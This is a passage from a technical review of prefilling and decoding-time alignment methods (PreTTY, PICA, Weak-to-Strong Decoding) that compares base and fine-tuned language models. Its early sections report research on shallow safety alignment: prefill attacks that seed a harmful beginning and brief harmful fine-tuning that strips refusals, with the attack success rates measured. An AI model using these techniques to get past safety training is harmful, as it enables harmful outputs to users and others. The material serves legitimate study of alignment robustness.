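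Qi and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the low values at later positions, based on how safety training works. People who write training examples rarely write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses, which almost never begin harmfully once it has learned to open with a refusal. Training then has little effect on what the model does after a harmful beginning.

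Qi and colleagues also measured KL on the right kind of text, but for a different pair of models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and had the fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI instructions. They then compared it with the original chat model on those answers, and the KL was again markedly higher at early positions. After six gradient steps, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. If we treat the fine-tuned model as the target, this is a genuine early peak. But the training was very short and only had to remove refusals from a finished assistant, which is probably much easier than turning a base model into an assistant.

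### Models that differ beyond the opening

Later work on safety training has produced other profiles. Most of the starting models in these studies were already chat or reasoning models, so the curves mainly show what safety training added to an existing assistant. A comparison with a true base model would also include the gap between that base model and the assistant.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) compared Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B before and after training with several methods. With direct preference optimization, the KL divergence between the trained and original models was mainly in the first few tokens. The same was true of negative preference optimization, which only lowers the probability of harmful responses.

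Supervised fine-tuning gave a larger and more even KL that reached deeper into the response, provided that the training data included refusals that begin after a fragment of a harmful answer. W-DOOR, Zhao and colleagues' method, gave a still larger KL. It combines such refusals with negative preference optimization and puts extra weight on the tokens that matter most for refusing.

The deeper changes coincided with better resistance to attackers who prefill a harmful beginning. On Llama-3-8B, these attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time against the original model, 21.0% after direct preference optimization, 7.1% after fine-tuning with the added refusals, and 3.4% after W-DOOR.

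The profile therefore depends on the training method as well as the starting model, so a curve for one fine-tuned model may be wrong for another model fine-tuned from the same starting point. But Zhao and colleagues scored text from their own training data, so the gaps could be smaller on responses to new prompts.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately moved the critical tokens to a later position. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Before each reply, the model writes a line about the user's intent and then a line with its decision to comply or refuse. They compared three versions: the trained model with instructions to use this format, the untrained model with the same instructions, and the untrained model without them.

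The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models that had the instructions was spread over the positions before the decision, peaked near the decision, and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the plain model at the first position and continued to differ from it throughout.

These curves are hard to interpret because the scored texts were the plain model's greedy replies to the last turn of each attack, and those replies have no intent line or decision line. Ma and colleagues marked the decision point based on where it falls in the models' own responses, so the peak is at the right distance from the start but in text with no decision. The lasting gap from the plain model may also partly reflect format, since the instructions specified a different kind of response.

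The untrained model's replies were safe in all 104 test conversations when a refusal decision was written into its response. This intervention is better evidence that the decision matters. If a target model uses a format like this, the prefilled opening should probably run to the end of the decision line rather than stop after one or two tokens.

*SAVeR²* reports the most persistent difference, with the KL staying high at all positions on safety prompts. This fits how its reasoning models were trained, which added new material throughout the response. They first trained on 100 examples in which the reasoning assesses the request, identifies and explains the harmful intent, refuses and suggests a safe alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewarded explicit safety analysis in the reasoning, along with safe and useful answers.

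The paper's description of the measurement omits the model size and which model wrote the scored text. The average at each position covers only the responses long enough to reach it, so a few long responses could account for much of the right-hand side of the curve.

An early peak can still appear in recent models. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B with and without a strict instruction to refuse, using 500 responses that the uninstructed model had written to harmful prompts. The KL divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. Both had the same weights, so this pattern reflects the effect of the instruction, not of training.

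The sustained gap in Fu and colleagues' results is between the instructed copy and ThinkSafe, a version of the model fine-tuned on safe responses the model had generated itself. The gap measures how far fine-tuning fell short of reproducing the instructed copy, not how far it moved the model from its starting point. Fu and colleagues also averaged the KL over both directions, so their values cannot be used in the chain-rule sum.

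Their analysis of individual tokens is worth copying. For each token that appeared at least 15 times, they compared its average KL with the average that its positions alone would predict. The KL was well above this baseline for "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for formatting marks such as the double asterisk for bold text. Early position therefore doesn't fully explain why the models disagreed at these tokens. The same comparison on the target's own responses could help a user find later words where the base model needs help.

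### Reading the plot

The total KL alone cannot show what kind of help the base model needs. The table gives three invented profiles of 200-token responses, each with a total KL of 6 nats. The last column assumes that the target supplies the first two tokens and the ten later tokens with the highest KL.

| Profile | KL at positions 1–2 | KL at later positions | Left after a two-token opening | Left after ten more tokens from the target |
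|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 5.5 nats | 0.5 nats, spread evenly | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Repeated peaks | 1.0 nat | ten peaks of 0.5 nats | 5.0 nats | 0 nats |
| Sustained gap | 0.06 nats | 0.03 nats at every position | 5.9 nats | 5.6 nats |

Prefilling suits cases where the two models differ most in the first few tokens and nearly agree afterwards. The prefill should end just after the last of the large early differences. Wang and colleagues' reasoning model is a promising case because the difference peaks in the first two positions. If responses are long, the later differences still need to be added up, because many small ones can make a large total.

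If the difference peaks repeatedly later in the response, prefilling the opening fixes only the beginning, and the base model needs correcting throughout. A few corrections may be enough, since in the example correcting twelve of the 200 tokens removes the whole difference. But it is hard to know where to make them without running the target model at every position, which the method is meant to avoid. One option is to make them where the base model is uncertain. Lin and colleagues' chat models probably fall between this profile and an early peak, because their differences from the base models shrink with position but can still appear later at words such as "However" and "Remember".

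A sustained gap usually means that training changed the model in a way that a prefilled opening cannot reproduce. However, fine-tuned models are often more confident than base models, and this harmless difference can also cause a sustained gap, so it should be ruled out first. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at each position, and the target gives the better one 99% while the base model gives it 80%. The KL is then 0.18 nats per position, or 36 nats over 200 positions, although both models always prefer the same token. This case is easy to recognize in the rank plot because nearly every position is unshifted.

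The remedy is to lower the base model's sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable. In this example, a temperature of about 0.3 would turn 80% into 99%. The user can recompute the KL at the lower temperature without generating new text. If the gap persists in single responses and not only in the average, a longer opening will only postpone the problem. The user would do better to keep the fine-tuned model for those prompts, or to train the base model.

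## Borrowing one or two tokens

In August 2024, Zhan and colleagues published PreTTY ("Prefix Text as a Yarn"), the first method that offered a short borrowed opening as a replacement for fine-tuning a base model. The "yarn" is the few tokens that tie the base model to its fine-tuned version. Zhan and colleagues reported that one or two such tokens bring a base model to as much as 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This figure is about right for translation, but a better-worded prompt does just as well when the output is in English. The results on the other two tasks, summarization and part-of-speech tagging, are harder to interpret.

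### Agreement at the second token

The method came from a comparison between Llama-2-7B and a version of it that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They considered using Meta's Llama-2-Chat as the target model, but it sometimes declined to answer on safety grounds.

They gave both models the same translation instruction and compared the models' next-token predictions, once after the instruction alone and once after the instruction plus the first token of the fine-tuned model's answer.

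After the instruction alone, the two models' choices of next token differed widely. The base model was often confident, but only because it was continuing the instruction as a piece of text. After the extra token, the two models mostly made the same choice, and the KL divergence between them fell sharply. Where their top choices still differed, the fine-tuned model's choice was among the base model's 20 most probable tokens 90.8% of the time.

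Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a token in the top 20 is not there by chance. But greedy decoding takes only the first-ranked token, even when a better one ranks just below it. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at points where a token in the wrong language was among the likely candidates. A token in the right language was in the top three 99.29% of the time, but a wrong-language token ranked first in 56.74% of cases.

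The 90.8% figure also measures agreement only at the second token of the response. It does not show whether the two models would still agree at the tenth or thirtieth token, when the base model would be continuing its own text. The translation scores are better evidence about later tokens, because a translation that went wrong halfway would score badly.

Another comparison in the same paper supports the diagnosis more strongly. The Alpaca data are almost entirely in English, but fine-tuning on them raised Llama-2-7B's English-to-Ukrainian score from 0.2 to 24.0 on a scale of 100. The model can hardly have learned Ukrainian from English examples, so it must have had most of the ability already and failed to use it when prompted.

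### Three sources for the opening

Zhan and colleagues took their openings from three places, chosen to suit languages with different amounts of data:

- The target model, which writes the first tokens of its own answer. They call this the SFT prior.
- A small specialist model trained for the task, which they call the refined prior. For translation this was the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. For summarization it was a version of Google's mT5, and for part-of-speech tagging a model called Unicoder.
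- A bilingual dictionary, which supplies what they call a pseudo prior. They merged word lists from Wiktionary and two other collections, with between about 14,000 and 323,000 entries per language pair. For summaries, a program first picked out keywords from the article, and the dictionary then translated them.

The opening had two tokens for translation and summarization, because the first token of an answer is sometimes a punctuation mark or a number, which gives the base model very little information. A second token usually makes up for that. Openings taken from a dictionary had only one token. If the first word of the sentence wasn't in the dictionary, the method moved on to the first word that was. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, the opening was the first word's label.

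### One translation, step by step

In the paper's example, a model must translate into Ukrainian an English sentence in which a researcher says "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic". With the small translation model as the source, the procedure is as follows.

1. The prompt is an ordinary instruction to translate from English to Ukrainian, followed by the sentence. Left alone at this point, the base model often carries on in English.
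2. NLLB-200 translates the sentence. Suppose its translation starts with a quotation mark and then "Зараз", which means "now".
3. The user keeps the first two tokens and throws the rest away. Llama-2 often splits Ukrainian words into pieces, so these tokens might be the quotation mark and the first few letters of "Зараз". NLLB-200 splits text differently from Llama-2, so the opening has to pass from one to the other as plain text.
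4. The user adds the opening to the end of the prompt, and Llama-2-7B continues from there with its weights unchanged.
5. The user cuts off anything that follows the translation.

One token may not be enough, because an English continuation could also start with the quotation mark. The Cyrillic letters after it rule out English.

Taking the opening from a dictionary instead would give "ми" for the same sentence, because its first word is "We". A good Ukrainian translation can start with "ми", but in many sentences the two languages put different words first. In those cases, the base model has to continue from an opening that no translator would have chosen.

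As a last step, Zhan and colleagues cleaned each model's output according to its style and then checked it by hand, so that only the wanted text remained. A base model that translated a sentence correctly and then rambled on would therefore not have lost points for rambling, but anyone using the method without that cleaning would see the extra text.

### Translation

The main test used Flores-101, a set of sentences with professional translations in many languages. The main score was spBLEU, which measures how many short sequences of tokens a translation shares with the reference translation. The table gives average spBLEU for Llama-2-7B. The first column covers translation between English and either Chinese or Ukrainian, in both directions. The next two columns split those four directions, and the last covers German–French and Chinese–Portuguese, also in both directions.

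| Model and help | All English pairs | Into English | Out of English | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain instruction | 7.3 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Base model, tuned prompt | 18.9 | 29.3 | 8.5 | 14.1 |
| Base model, dictionary word | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| Base model, target's tokens | 23.4 | 28.7 | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| Base model, NLLB's tokens | 24.2 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Target model (Alpaca) | 23.9 | 29.0 | 18.8 | 20.5 |

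Two tokens from the target model close nearly the whole gap between the base model and the target. Two tokens from NLLB-200 close it completely on the English pairs, even though NLLB-200 is less than a tenth the size of either model.

The tuned prompt deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The first of its two lines names the source language and gives the sentence, and the second is a label such as "English Translation:". With this prompt and no prefilled tokens, the base model translates into English as well as it does with NLLB's tokens, and slightly better than the target model. Prefilling therefore beats the prompt only when translating into other languages. About 90% of Llama-2's pretraining text was English, so it has a strong tendency to write English, and a label in the prompt does less to overcome this than a word or two of the right language.

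Zhan and colleagues didn't report results for the tuned prompt and the opening together. They also didn't try the usual way of prompting a base model to translate, which is to show it a few finished translations first. The table therefore can't show how much an opening would add to either kind of prompt.

Scores from COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation, followed much the same pattern. On the English pairs, the base model averaged 59.5 alone, 83.3 with the target's tokens and 83.7 with NLLB's. The target itself also averaged 83.7.

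With two borrowed tokens, the Mistral-7B base model outscored its target, Mistral-Instruct. On the English pairs, the base model scored 10.7 on its own and Mistral-Instruct scored 20.1. The base model scored 22.3 when it continued from Mistral-Instruct's first two tokens and 23.7 when it continued from NLLB's. The largest difference was from English to Chinese, where Mistral-Instruct scored 6.6 and the base model, continuing from Mistral-Instruct's two tokens, scored 13.8. These higher scores make the base model a poor imitation of the target, but they also mean that the continuation came from the base model's own ability and not from copying the target.

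Meta has not published Llama-2's pretraining data, which might include the Flores-101 translations. Zhan and colleagues therefore repeated the test on sentences from WMT23, a 2023 translation competition whose reference translations came out almost three months after Llama-2. BLEU, averaged over translation from English to Ukrainian, Chinese and Hebrew, was 3.5 for the base model, 12.7 with the target's tokens, 13.2 with NLLB's tokens and 13.7 for the target itself. Memorized test data therefore do not explain the effect.

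Results for Hebrew were weak in that test. The base model scored 0.3, and NLLB's tokens raised its score to 2.3, the same as the target's. Neither model can translate usefully into Hebrew, even though the ratio of the two scores indicates perfect performance. An opening can get a base model to use the abilities it has, but this one had little ability to translate into Hebrew.

### Summaries and part-of-speech tags

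The other two tasks were summarizing an article in a different language from the original, and labelling words in French, Chinese, Portuguese, Russian and Arabic. Even the fine-tuned models could not produce stable summaries from an instruction alone, so every model was first given one fixed example of a summary.

The table shows ROUGE-L for the summaries, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and F1 for the tags, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds. For the prefilled base models, the paper's average ROUGE-L scores do not match its scores for the separate language pairs, so the averages below come from the separate scores.

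| Model and help | Summaries, Llama-2 | Summaries, Mistral | Tags, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no opening | 8.7 | 12.7 | 34.6 |
| Base model, target's opening | 7.7 | 9.2 | 40.8 |
| Base model, dictionary opening | 9.9 | 11.7 | not tested |
| Base model, specialist's opening | 12.1 | 15.7 | 46.6 |
| Target model | 7.4 | 7.8 | 36.5 |

In summarization, the base models were already better than their fine-tuned versions when given one example in the prompt, and borrowing the target's first two tokens made them worse on average. Scores dropped most for Russian summaries of Arabic articles. On LaSE, which compares meaning and also checks that the summary is in the right language, Mistral-7B fell from 23.3 to 3.2. Llama-2-7B fell from 15.5 to 0.8, close to its target's score of 1.3. The target may well have started many of these summaries in the wrong language, with the base model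 then continuing in that language.

The specialist's opening helped both models, but it had an advantage the others lacked because developers had fine-tuned the mT5 model on training data from CrossSum, which also supplied the test articles. The specialist's first two tokens probably gave the base model information about how these summaries tend to begin.

For tagging, the target's opening raised average F1 by about six points, although it lowered the score slightly for Chinese (from 36.2 to 33.5) and Arabic (from 32.1 to 31.1). Zhan and colleagues checked how often the supplied labels were correct. For Portuguese, the target's first label was right only 3.7% of the time, yet F1 rose from 33.2 to 45.3. The label probably helped by showing the base model what kind of output to produce, since a label that was nearly always wrong couldn't have taught it grammar. The prompt asked for a structured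 list pairing each word with a tag, and the opening showed how such a list begins.

A correct label did help more. Unicoder's first label was right 88.5% of the time for Portuguese, and F1 with its openings was 50.6.

### What makes an opening work

A wrong label can help with tagging, but starting a translation with a random word in the target language mostly lowered scores when Zhan and colleagues tested it from English to Chinese. The base model alone scored 7.7 on spBLEU and 72.0 on COMET. A random Chinese modal verb gave 8.0 and 68.3, a random adverb 6.4 and 63.7, and a random word of any kind 6.2 and 57.1. A dictionary translation of a word from the source sentence raised the scores to 12.0 and 75.7.

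So the first word must suit the sentence as well as be in the right language. A wrong opening did less harm in tagging, probably because a wrong tag is still a tag and leaves the words of the sentence unchanged. In translation, a wrong first word commits the model to the wrong content.

They also varied the length of the opening, using NLLB's tokens. Scores generally rose as the opening grew, but the largest gain came from the first two tokens. That early gain fits the explanation about punctuation. Some of the later gain is expected whatever the base model does, because each extra token replaces a little of its translation with NLLB's.

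### How well the claims hold up

To calculate PreTTY's headline figures, Zhan and colleagues divided each of the prefilled base model's scores by the target's and then averaged the ratios. For Llama-2 on summaries, the specialist's opening reached 490.6% of the target's performance, largely because the target scored close to zero on one language pair. On Arabic articles with Russian summaries, the target scored 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3 on the three metrics, while the prefilled model scored 1.5, 7.9 and 30.1, giving ratios of about 15, 16 and 23. The average over the other three language pairs is about 1.6. By the same measure, the base model with no opening reached 262.4%.

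The ratio can also overstate a model's translation performance, because COMET gives partial credit to text that is barely a translation. From English to Ukrainian, the base model with the plain instruction scored only 0.2 spBLEU, but its COMET score of 32.4 was 39% of the target's. Averaged over the English pairs, the unaided base model reached 52.5% of the target, although its spBLEU was less than a third of the target's. The raw scores are a much better guide, and for translation they support the main claim.

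The results only partly support Zhan and colleagues' claim that dictionary openings still beat "costly prompt engineering". On the English pairs, dictionary openings scored higher than the tuned prompt on COMET (77.1 against 73.7) and slightly lower on spBLEU. When neither language was English, they scored lower on both, with 13.1 against 14.1 on spBLEU and 69.3 against 73.4 on COMET. From Portuguese to Chinese, a dictionary word did worse than no opening at all, at 5.0 against 7.3. The tuned prompt was only two lines long, so it is hard to see why using it would be costly. A dictionary is still a reasonable choice for translating out of English into a language with no specialist model, where it scored 15.1 against the prompt's 8.5.

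Zhan and colleagues don't report how well the specialist models do when they finish the job themselves, which is the comparison a practical user would most want. In tagging, Unicoder alone would almost certainly do far better than the hybrid, so it is the better choice for someone who has it. It got the first label right between 80% and 89% of the time in all five languages, while Llama-2 with Unicoder's opening reached an average F1 of 46.6. The first word of a sentence may be easier to tag than the rest, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. For translation the answer is less obvious, and without NLLB's own scores we can't tell from the paper whether the large model adds anything.

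The opening also supplies part of the answer, which could raise the score. In a 40-token translation, two borrowed tokens make up 5% of the text. That could not account for a rise from 0.2 to 24.1 in English-to-Ukrainian, but it could account for smaller differences, such as the 0.8 points between NLLB's tokens and the target's on the English pairs. The effect could be larger in tagging. If a sentence has 20 words and the score includes the supplied label, replacing a label that is right 3.7% of the time with one that is right 88.5% of the time adds about four points directly. The actual difference between the two openings in Portuguese was 5.3 points.

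Two controls would have separated the leak from the effect on the base model. The first is to score only the words after the hand-over point. The second is to give the specialist's tokens to the fine-tuned target model as well, because a higher score for the base model is weak evidence that it outperforms the target model if only the base model received those tokens.

Finally, the experiments covered three narrow tasks and two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. In translation and tagging, answers are short, and the form of a good one is fixed almost as soon as it starts. Neither is true of most answers from a chat assistant. Newer base models have often seen more text in other languages and more worked answers, so they may need less help. The experiments also did not test values or safety. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) accordingly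 lists PreTTY under "task-specific alignment", apart from methods that aim at safety or ethics.

### What came after

Later work also uses short openings but gets them from other sources. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use token cues that are two tokens long, like most of PreTTY's openings, but they use the same two for every problem.

Fixed openings can also control language. *Language Matters* (2025) used them on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often in a different language from the user's. For each language, the researchers sampled a model's reasoning and picked the most common phrase in the first five to ten tokens. Starting the reasoning with that phrase brought its language into line with the question's. The result shows that the choice of language remains sensitive to the first few tokens even after extensive further training. Because the models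 had already had that training, it does not show that a fixed opening can replace fine-tuning.

The closest successor in ordinary English chat is PICA, which Liu, Li and colleagues developed at about the same time as PreTTY and described in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025). It needs no second model. The base model first writes ten tokens from a prompt that includes several worked examples of good answers. PICA then removes the examples, and the model continues from those ten tokens with only the question as its prompt.

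Liu and colleagues tested this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 compared each answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 24.7 | 33.7 | 43.3 |
| Examples for the first ten tokens only | 42.1 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| Examples throughout | 42.5 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
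| Fine-tuned version | 40.5 | 55.3 | 62.8 |

Writing the first ten tokens with the examples in view worked nearly as well as keeping the examples for the whole answer, and the method ran about five times as fast. The full version of PICA scores a few points higher, but it goes beyond prefilling because it also copies some of the model's internal states from the first stage to the second. A GPT-4 judge tends to favour longer answers, so the comparison with the fine-tuned models is less certain than the one among the base-model versions.

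The opening improved safety less. On a five-point scale, Llama-2-7B's average safety score rose only from 1.05 to 1.78, while its fine-tuned version scored 5.00. Mistral-7B improved much more, from 1.61 to 4.17.

PICA needed a longer opening than PreTTY. At about eight tokens, its win rate passed that of the version that used examples throughout, and the improvement slowed at around ten. This makes sense because the first two tokens of a chat answer, such as "There are", leave much more undecided than the first two tokens of a translation.

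For some requests, even ten tokens were too few. PICA often did badly when the user asked for a list, such as one of famous musicians. Liu and colleagues compared the base model's predictions with and without the examples and found that the difference grew again at the start of each new item. Their explanation is that the items are fairly independent, so a good start to the first does little to help with the fourth. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a small aligned model supply tokens wherever the base model becomes uncertain, which can happen at any point in the response.

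## Letting a small aligned model write the opening

PICA switches after ten tokens on every prompt, which is probably too early for some answers and too late for others. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets the switching point separately for each response. A small aligned model starts the answer, and a much larger base model takes over once it can predict what the small model is writing. With this help, the base models scored far higher in chat and no lower in maths and code. But on the main chat benchmark, the small model alone scored about twice as high as the two models combined, so it isn't obvious what the large model adds.

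### The hand-over rule

The method is called Weak-to-Strong Decoding. The small model m drafts up to 512 tokens in response to the prompt x. The base model B then computes, in a single pass, the probability it would have given each drafted token.

Single probabilities fluctuate a lot, so the method smooths them. At each position i, it takes the geometric mean over the last w tokens:

$$\bar p_i = \Big(\prod_{j=i-w+1}^{i} B(y_j \mid x, h_j)\Big)^{1/w}$$

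where hⱼ is the draft before position j. The hand-over point is the first position at which this mean reaches a threshold γ:

$$k = \min\{\, i : \bar p_i \ge \gamma \,\}$$

The method keeps the first k tokens of the draft as the opening and discards the rest, and the base model continues from there. By default, w is 6 and γ is 0.8.

Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors. The numbers below are invented.

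| Position | Drafted token | Base model's probability | Mean of last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Here | 0.05 | – |
| 2 | are | 0.85 | – |
| 3 | some | 0.40 | – |
| 4 | tips | 0.50 | – |
| 5 | for | 0.60 | – |
| 6 | keeping | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 7 | basil | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 8 | alive | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 9 | indoors | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 10 | : | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The mean passes 0.8 at position 11, so the base model takes over just after the number of the first tip. Without smoothing, it would have taken over at position 2, because "are" is easy to predict after "Here", even though almost any answer was still possible at that point.

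Six probabilities reach a geometric mean of 0.8 only if their product is at least 0.26, so one token with a probability below 26% blocks the hand-over until it leaves the window. Base models rarely predict six tokens in a row this well in free prose, but they can in stock phrases, in list formatting, and where the draft repeats the user's words.

The rule therefore tests whether the draft is predictable, and a predictable draft can still be bad. A small model stuck in a loop would pass quickly, while one writing an original poem might run to the 512-token limit. In terms of the two-term error for small source models, a high mean suggests that the base and small models now agree, but both could still be far from a large target model.

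### Is the start really the hard part?

Song and colleagues first tested whether base models struggle mainly with the beginning of an answer. They took the first 100 tokens of a well-aligned answer to each of more than 700 prompts. Base models then wrote nine 100-token openings for each prompt.

The researchers ranked the ten openings twice, once by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and once by the score a reward model gave to the full response generated from each opening. The aligned openings ranked in the middle on perplexity but tended to lead to responses that scored better.

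The moderate perplexity is encouraging for prefilling. Token for token, the aligned openings were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own attempts. A base model is well able to produce such openings, but it has no particular tendency to do so.

The reward result is weaker evidence because it is partly circular. The reward model, ArmoRM, had also been used to pick the well-aligned answers from several candidates. The openings therefore came from text already known to score well with ArmoRM, and they were part of every response it scored.

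In a second check, they measured how well base models predicted the next 50 tokens at each point in an aligned answer. Perplexity fell as the models saw more of the answer, with the fastest drop at the start. But most text gets easier to predict as the context grows, so without the same measurement for ordinary answers, we can't tell how much of the drop has to do with alignment.

### How Pilot-3B was trained

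The small model in the main experiments is Pilot-3B. Song and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, and trained it further with direct preference optimization on a new dataset called GenerAlign.

GenerAlign has 31,398 prompts. More than half come from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and most of the others come from UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. There are also about 2,300 questions with false premises and 2,200 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GenerAlign has no maths or coding tasks. Three open chat models answered each prompt, and ArmoRM selected the preferred and rejected answers.

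One of those chat models was Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama-3.1-70B, a fine-tuned relative of a base model that Pilot-3B was later supposed to align. Pilot-3B therefore learned its style partly from the kind of model that prefilling is meant to make unnecessary. Song and colleagues call their method "low-resource". That is fair for their own training, since a 3-billion-parameter model takes little compute to fine-tune and the same one served three base models, but they relied on a large model that someone else had already aligned.

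### Results on chat, maths and code

The main chat benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the test used for PICA, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. The table compares the combinations with the small models working alone.

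| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.45 | 82.18 | 54.27 |
| Llama-3-70B with Pilot-3B | 20.13 | 82.18 | 56.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.48 | 82.34 | 51.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with Pilot-3B | 23.65 | 82.49 | 53.05 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.33 | 82.56 | 62.80 |
| Gemma-2-27B with Pilot-3B | 23.32 | 85.52 | 65.85 |
| Pilot-3B alone | 43.79 | 77.26 | 49.39 |
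| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct alone | 19.95 | 79.45 | 54.27 |

Pilot-3B's openings raised the win rates of all three base models by about 18 to 21 points. The six other methods in the comparison had much lower win rates. The best of them on this benchmark was URIAL, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt. Its win rates were 7.79 for Llama-3-70B, 9.82 for Llama-3.1-70B and 9.00 for Gemma-2-27B.

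The other benchmarks show the same ranking with smaller margins. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the share of Llama-3-70B's answers that were both true and informative rose from 48.71% to 87.88%, compared with 76.38% for URIAL. On MT-Bench, which has two-turn conversations, Gemma-2-27B scored 7.31 out of 10 with Pilot-3B. Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward gave 7.04.

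The improvements in code are small. Llama-3-70B gained 1.83 points on HumanEval, which is three more tasks out of 164. The GSM8K prompts already included four worked examples showing what a solution should look like, so an opening could add little. The openings did not hurt performance on either benchmark, even though Pilot-3B is worse at both than the base models.

### The small model on its own

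Pilot-3B alone won 43.79% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. When it wrote only the opening and a model up to 23 times larger finished the response, the win rate was about half that, between 20% and 24%. Llama-3-70B with an opening from Pilot-3B did about as well as the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did alone.

Song and colleagues report Pilot-3B's score when they describe its training but omit it from the main results table. They also argue against letting the small model write the whole response, because its limited capability "cannot handle the task as well as the base model". That is true on GSM8K, where Pilot-3B is about five points behind the base models, but by their own figures it does at least as well as them on AlpacaEval 2.

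Someone who already has Pilot-3B could more simply send chat prompts to it and maths problems to the base model. With Llama-3-70B as the base model, this would score 43.79 in chat and 82.18 in maths, compared with 20.13 and 82.18 for using Pilot-3B to prefill the base model's responses. Prefilling makes more sense for requests that need both a well-presented answer and a large model's knowledge. AlpacaEval 2 probably has some of these, but the results don't report them separately.

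The comparison also doesn't include an aligned 70-billion-parameter model as a target, so the results don't show how far the openings moved the base models towards one, which is what prefilling is meant to do.

### How much of the answer the small model writes

With a full window, the opening has at least six tokens. Song and colleagues don't report an average length, but their other results suggest that chat openings are often much longer than six tokens.

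Raising the limit on the draft from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 tokens improved the AlpacaEval 2 score in tests with Llama-3-70B, though the gains got smaller. A higher limit only makes a difference when a draft reaches the lower limit without passing the threshold, so the small model must have written more than 256 tokens in some responses.

They also read 100 of Llama-3-70B's AlpacaEval 2 responses to see where the small model handed over. In 57%, this happened partway through a detailed answer, such as a structured list. In 33%, it happened while the small model was still analysing the question, before the detailed answer. The other 10% fitted neither description. So in most cases the small model had already set the format and written some of the content, which PreTTY's two tokens are too short to do in a chat answer.

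Changing the other two settings gave similar results. Song and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and windows of 1, 6 and 12 tokens. Higher thresholds and wider windows both make the small model write more before the hand-over, and both improved the AlpacaEval 2 score substantially. We would expect this if Pilot-3B is the better model for this benchmark.

It is even harder to tell which model wrote what in the tests of harmlessness, truthfulness and two-turn chat, because the whole response had the same 512-token limit as the draft. The small model could have written all of it. Llama-3-70B's harmlessness score on HH-RLHF rose from 46.98 to 98.19, but a refusal is usually short and may well have ended before Llama-3-70B wrote anything. Song and colleagues don't report Pilot-3B's own scores on these tests.

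The hand-over came earlier on the maths problems in GSM8K than on AlpacaEval 2, and changing the settings hardly affected accuracy. Song and colleagues conclude that the draft quickly puts the base model on the path to a solution. Maths solutions may also be more predictable, especially after four worked examples, and so pass the threshold sooner whether or not the draft helps.

The base model does most of the problem-solving in maths. Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker base model, solved 33.59% of the GSM8K problems alone and 39.12% with openings from Pilot-3B, which solved 77.26% alone. If those openings had contained much of the solution, the combination would have scored closer to 77.26%.

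### The choice of small model and the cost

When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the openings instead of Pilot-3B, AlpacaEval 2 scores were lower but still above those of the base models alone, and GSM8K scores stayed about the same. A better small model therefore gives better results in chat, and Song and colleagues warn that a very weak one would mislead the base model. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested a related method in which small aligned models insert tokens throughout a response. Even reasonable choices of small model improved some base models but made others worse.

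Weak-to-Strong Decoding adds little time. On 20 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, its time per token was 0.84 times the base model's for Llama-3-70B, 1.03 times for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.99 times for Gemma-2-27B. Two methods that use a reward model to guide generation took between 2.0 and 3.7 times as long. But Weak-to-Strong Decoding needs memory for a second model, and Song and colleagues did not get the whole procedure to run in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models quickly. Running Pilot-3B alone would take much less computing power than any of these options.

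### What the judges reward

Song and colleagues think that the base model picks up "a helpful style" from the draft, and that their results show how important style is in preference alignment. If so, part of the improvement may come from how the answers look. Length control removes one known bias of the judge, but it doesn't correct for headings, bold text or a friendly tone.

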